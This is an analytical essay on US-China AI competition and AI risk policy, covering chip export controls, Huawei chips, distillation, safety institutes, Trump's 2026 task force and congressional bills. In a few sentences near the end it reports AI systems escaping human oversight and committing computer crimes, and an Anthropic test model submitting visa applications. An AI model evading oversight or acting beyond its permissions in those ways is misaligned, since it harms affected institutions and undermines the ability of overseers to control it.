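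The controls probably did more to create customers for Chinese chips. A Chinese AI company that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to buy slower chips from Huawei. After 2022 it had to consider what to do when its supply of Nvidia chips ran out. The government also added incentives, some of which Charles Sun of Yale lists in the DigiChina collection. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. In the same collection, Triolo writes that the 2021 plan treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation, while the 2026 plan aims to break bottlenecks and keep control of critical technologies.

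People have called China's project to build its own chipmaking tools its Manhattan Project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest circuits, and ASML cannot sell them to China. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters described a six-year government effort, which would have begun around 2019, when Washington was pressing the Dutch to block ASML's sales. The project is secret and urgent, but its purpose is to let China do without foreign suppliers.

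The results so far are mixed. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A large part of the gap comes from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine.

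DeepSeek shows how far a company can get with Huawei's chips. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 of them, which he thought equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, considers that four-to-one ratio about right for running a finished model, but puts Nvidia's advantage in training a leading model at eight or ten to one. By his estimate, the Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, but he found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for the first and most expensive stage. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

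The delivery company Meituan says it trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, though the model is well behind the best. He calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would take about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, while the same number of Nvidia's would take about five days. DeepSeek and Kimi's maker still seem to save their Nvidia chips for the most important training.

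American action clearly drove much of this, but American talk of decisive advantage explains much less of it, because the 2022 announcement did not mention AGI. Chinese officials didn't need to know Buchanan's views on scaling laws to see that their companies could no longer buy the best chips. They would have reacted in much the same way if Washington had justified the ban solely by citing hypersonic missiles. Theories about compute may have mattered indirectly, by making the controls broader and earlier.

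### Retaliation through minerals

China mines or refines most of the world's supply of several metals that electronics and weapons makers need. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, which are both used in chips. The Chinese response easiest to connect to an American decision came on 3 December 2024, when China banned sales of both metals to the United States one day after the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

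China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors and magnets, had little to do with AI. China began requiring licences for several of them in April 2025 as retaliation in a trade war, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on nearly every country. The Cairo Review predicted that electric-car makers would stop production for lack of supplies, and that Western countries would eventually have to build new mineral supply chains.

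Withholding gallium gives China bargaining power, as the 2025 deal over rare earths and chip-design software showed, but does not bring it closer to AGI. A government that thought it was in a race for permanent dominance would be less willing to trade its strongest leverage for software licences. Still, each country now holds back something the other needs, and each can cite this as proof of the other's hostility. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would increase enmity and make any later race more dangerous.

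### Competing anyway

The strongest objection to the critics is that China was already competing and needed no encouragement. A country with its industries and army would probably have pursued AI without American provocation. Janes reports that under China's 2026 plan the armed forces will move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous weapons. Meicen Sun, quoted by MIT FutureTech, says that five years ago Chinese science officials mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States, and many researchers noticed more confidence in the 2026 plan.

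But the evidence shows competition for something other than AGI. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, argues that the chip shortage and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to race to make AI more efficient, get it adopted and put it into machines. A country can succeed at all three without shutting others out. These races are much closer to Sacks's contest for market share than to Bostrom's contest for control of the world.

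In September 2026 three US security agencies made a more serious charge, accusing six Chinese companies (including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes Kimi) of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The method is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it is especially useful to a company that can't buy enough chips.

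Reuters looked into the accusation in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. One American official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Liang had told his investors that the gap was mostly due to resources. He thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans with a twentieth of their computing power, and hoped to cut the lag to six months or even three.

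If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese companies badly want to keep up, but not that anyone ordered them to reach AGI first. Copying is an unpromising way to get there first, because a company has to wait for its rival to finish a model before learning from it. Distillation also weakens the case for decisive advantage, since an American company that sells access to its best model helps others imitate it, and can avoid this only by keeping the model to itself.

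Washington and the American laboratories have since moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, according to *AI*, a newsletter post from late November (Parekh 2026). Parekh expects Chinese developers to depend much more on Huawei, and thinks the American lead may grow from between three and six months to about nine. It is too early to know how Beijing will respond to the new restrictions, but after 2022 it responded to losing Nvidia's chips by spending more on China's own.

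### What race talk did in China

American rhetoric has affected China, as have American export rules. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's opening claim of a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

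This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes how talk could matter even if no Chinese official believes in decisive advantage. Anyone in Beijing who proposes slowing down for safety now has to explain why China should do so while the United States says it intends to dominate. In the worked example, a statement like that lowers *p*, the chance that the rival will hold back, which makes restraint harder to defend. David Sacks could say that dominance meant the world running on American chips, but a Chinese official could easily have read the word as a threat.

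In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more broadly that treating AI as a race makes speed the priority, makes sharing information about risks politically awkward, and encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. She is particularly concerned that if an AI system failed and disrupted something important in another country, a government that already expected an attack might mistake the accident for one, and might have very little time to find out. She gives no figures to support these claims, and China's own restrictions on information contribute to the mistrust, but her argument doesn't depend on China racing for AGI.

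Triolo thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing certainly knew the American story about decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. No Chinese plan or speech up to December 2026 gives that story as a reason for building AGI. If Beijing does start a national programme, the critics will be able to point to the years of American restrictions and race talk that preceded it. But by then Chinese leaders will also have watched AI take over much of AI research, and they could draw their own conclusions from that.

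## Where the warnings led to oversight

British and American officials acted on the fear of losing control of AI three years before *Qiushi* wrote about it. They set up institutes to test AI models, made companies report on the most powerful ones, and persuaded China to sign a joint declaration on the dangers. Landau-Taylor's forecast doesn't predict any of this. But the risk thinkers deserve credit for these measures only if the measures pass the same tests as the chip controls and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project.

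### Britain in 2023

In March 2023 the British government proposed light regulation of AI in a white paper mostly about growth and innovation. In April it set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, partly so that Britain would have its own capabilities.

The policy changed within weeks. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street acknowledged for the first time that AI might pose an existential threat. On 30 May all three men signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. About a week later Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had written in the Financial Times in April that the world must slow down the race to "God-like AI". He refocused the taskforce on testing models for dangerous abilities.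 His advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who had signed the statement, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who has worked for years on keeping AI under human control.

The 22-word extinction statement mentions only the danger of AI, not a decisive advantage, so it gave people who learned about AI risk from it no new reason to race.

The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberately or by accident. Some British politicians had wanted Sunak to exclude China, and he compromised by holding the second day's talks without it. In those talks, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

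Sunak gave his reasons in a speech a week before the summit. He listed cyberattacks, fraud, terrorists building chemical or biological weapons and, in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity losing control of AI altogether. He told people not to lose sleep over that last risk.

The British case passes the tests more easily than any of the American decisions to race. The people who gave the warning met the prime minister, the policy changed soon afterwards, and he repeated their most distinctive fear in public. ChatGPT and Sunak's wish for Britain to lead in some field might have been enough to produce a summit, but they probably wouldn't have turned a fund for British capabilities into a laboratory for testing other people's models. Britain gave up little by showing restraint, though, because it had little chance of building superintelligence first (DeepMind is in London but belongs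 to Google) and nobody at Bletchley had to stop doing anything.

### Biden's executive order

Two days before the summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government about its plans, how it protected the model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. The company did not have to stop or wait for permission. No company was known to have used that much computing power on one model.

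Most of the order concerned fraud, discrimination, privacy, jobs and competition. The risk thinkers' influence is clearest in the order's definition of potentially dangerous models, which covers those that could help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, or "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception". Few people outside the AI risk debate worried about the last of these in 2023.

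They also had access. Ben Buchanan, who had worked on the chip controls, also worked on the order. That December, Politico reported that RAND, then run by Jason Matheny, had helped draft the reporting rule and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Think tanks were not the only source of the president's alarm. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden much more to worry about.

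The administration would have issued some order on AI anyway. It was already concerned about discrimination and privacy, and it had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" before ChatGPT came out. But without the warnings, the order probably would not have included the reporting rule, with its threshold based on computing power. The chip controls showed the same pattern, so if the warnings count as an influence on those controls, they must also count as an influence on the order.

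The order also told the White House to write a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. Critics of racing would see signs of a race in its first two aims, which were for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI and for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use more AI.

Trump revoked the order, but parts of the system survived. California adopted the threshold of 10^26 calculations in SB 53. The Commerce Department kept the safety institute it had founded in 2023, where Christiano became head of AI safety. In June 2025, however, the department removed "safety" from the institute's name and told its staff to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. The summits had already lost their purpose by February 2025, when Vance said in Paris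 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration.

By autumn 2026 Trump's Commerce Department was reviewing leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before release. The reviews were voluntary, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to a very similar arrangement with the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute in August 2024.

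### Agreements with China

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks with each other on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement shows that two rivals can agree on a limit for AI during a dispute over chips. It is weak evidence of the risk thinkers' influence. People have worried about computers starting a nuclear war since the Cold War, and the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. Nothing in the statement depends on superintelligence. Both leaders also gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and it included no inspections.

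In May 2026 Transformer noted a Wall Street Journal report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. He may have wanted talks in order to set that standard, out of concern about China rather than about losing control of AI.

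Reuters later mentioned talks in July at which Chinese officials defended distillation, so the two governments did discuss AI that summer, at least as a trade grievance. If they reached any agreement on safety, it has had little publicity, and the known results are too limited to credit to anyone's warnings.

### The companies ask to slow down

By September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had publicly supported slowing AI development, and chatbot subscribers had sued them for it. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers called this an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

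The request makes sense in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that takes precautions alone mostly improves its rivals' chances. A company that fears both losing control of AI and its competitors would want everyone to slow down together, but so would a company that only wanted to keep its lead and spend less on data centres. The leaders' public statements fit either motive, but they mark a change from 2024 and 2025, when companies told officials that any delay would help China.

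Some of the people who warn about AI risk run AI companies, so their access needs no proof in this case. It is harder to judge whether they influenced the government.

### From "hoax" to task force

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. A week later he suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely, and announced that the government would call AI "super intelligence". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) agreed to an accord on the technology. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI.

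In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, points to another clause of the accord. It encourages the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is part of what Amodei had asked for. That doesn't mean they are allowed to agree to slow down. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

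On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't show that Bostrom's ideas had reached him or that the task force will focus on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The task force's stated mandate puts winning first and safety second. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump's announcement, which said the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton described the job as assessing risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Scott Kupor, one of the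 task force's leaders and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win".

The task force's first work, however, was about safety. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on risk. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third is, or is close to, the subject Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. The three areas don't include China or jobs.

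The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic a security risk in the spring, is to build the reporting system. But no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

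In early November Trump told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. Scott Alexander estimates that laws like New York's would shorten America's lead by only a few days. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In early December the task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, its firmest demand so far. Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

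Groups concerned about AI risk were lobbying, but their letter of 16 September doesn't explain why Trump changed his tone. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others addressed it to the Senate. They described advanced AI as a "plausibly existential" risk and asked for binding federal standards, but didn't mention China. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

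The letter itself points to a stronger cause, that summer's wave of incidents in which AI systems escaped human oversight, some of them committing computer crimes. Nguyen mentions OpenAI incidents that compromised the technology company Hugging Face and institutions around the world. Such incidents could worry a government that had never read Bostrom. But the summer was over when Trump said "hoax", so the incidents alone can't explain the timing. Public anxiety before the November midterm elections may explain the rest. Kupor told Axios that the task force had to show Americans it took their concerns seriously.

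The officials pushing for oversight inside the administration were Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Neither had a background in AI risk. David Sacks, who knew the arguments about AI risk much better, was on the other side with Michael. The warnings therefore do poorly on the five tests. They provided words for what had gone wrong, as they may have done for Washington after ChatGPT, but crediting them with the task force would be as unfair as blaming them for the Action Plan. Futerman's partly awake government, which passes modest measures because voters are worried, better describes what happened.

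### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has gone further than the White House, at least on paper. By mid-September 2026, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI (compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

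Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the mildest bill and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

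Of these proposals, the limit on the speed of progress comes closest to the risk thinkers' own ideas. It is aimed at Bostrom's feedback loop and at the possibility that capabilities will advance faster than anyone can test them, rather than at fraud or biased hiring, which it would do little to prevent. The draft would therefore restrain the process in which supporters of racing want to get ahead.

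Sponsors have given more than one reason for acting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. He said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules, and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An appeal to American leadership seems to be expected in Washington even for a safety bill. By the standard applied to the 2024 commission's report, his statements about leadership and catastrophic risk are both poor evidence of what he really wanted.

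The proposals became tougher on companies over the year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The September letter had asked for this protection, along with independent evaluations and binding standards. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies might have secured the protection without the Future of Life Institute, since they have their own reasons to defend state laws on children and chatbots.

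Anthropic, an organisation close to the risk thinkers, was an exception. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Anthropic has long defended building frontier AI partly on the grounds that a leading company gets a hearing in Washington, but critics thought it used that hearing to ask for less oversight.

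None of the three proposals has become law, but neither has the commission's AGI Manhattan Project, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the project as a gesture while counting the proposals as achievements. The one difference is that several legislators of both parties have now worked on the details of a regulator, while nobody in Congress seems to have done the same for the project.

### Beall's two races

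Trump's condition for guardrails assumes a single race, in which safety is acceptable if it doesn't require giving up too much. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI at the Pentagon, thinks there are two. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk to technologists and policy people, he described a familiar race with China for economic and military supremacy, and a second towards superintelligence, in which humanity competes against time and its own creations. "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second," he said.

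For the first race, Beall wants tighter export controls, faster military adoption of AI, deregulation, and perhaps 20 more deals like the one to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. For the second, he wants Manhattan Project-scale funding for research on controlling AI, classified tests for loss of control, and an AGI treaty with China. He says the race to AGI can't be won, "only survived". If AGI threatened the constitutional order, he would consider nationalising its development.

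Beall says that until recently, many people who worried about AGI thought it dangerous to discuss the subject in Washington at all, because doing so might speed up what they feared. The two leaders Landau-Taylor questioned in 2013 had no answer to the arms-race objection, but some of their colleagues evidently responded to it by keeping quiet. Beall thinks their silence was a mistake that left officials unprepared.

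His distinction helps sort policies. Putting existing AI into a logistics office helps in the first race and hardly affects the second. Stopping Chinese developers from renting restricted chips slows a rival without making American systems more capable. He asked for this 18 months before the Commerce Department did it. But new data centres and power stations serve both races, because the same companies are building products for the first and trying to reach superintelligence. Deregulation to "dominate" commercially would speed those companies up too.

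Beall accepts, however, that AGI might bring a "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage". An official who believes that will see the second race as the way to win the first. Beall answers, as Max Tegmark does, that nobody knows how to steer such a system, so nobody can gain that advantage. But if the research Beall wants succeeded, racing could become the best choice again, as it did after the safety breakthrough in the worked example.

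A treaty made beforehand might survive this if each side could verify the other's compliance. Beall would open the negotiations by telling Beijing that America will outcompete it commercially and militarily but is "not suicidal". Chinese officials who had read the Action Plan would readily believe that America intended to outcompete them. They would then have to decide whether a country determined to win everywhere else would hold back from the one system that might settle the contest.
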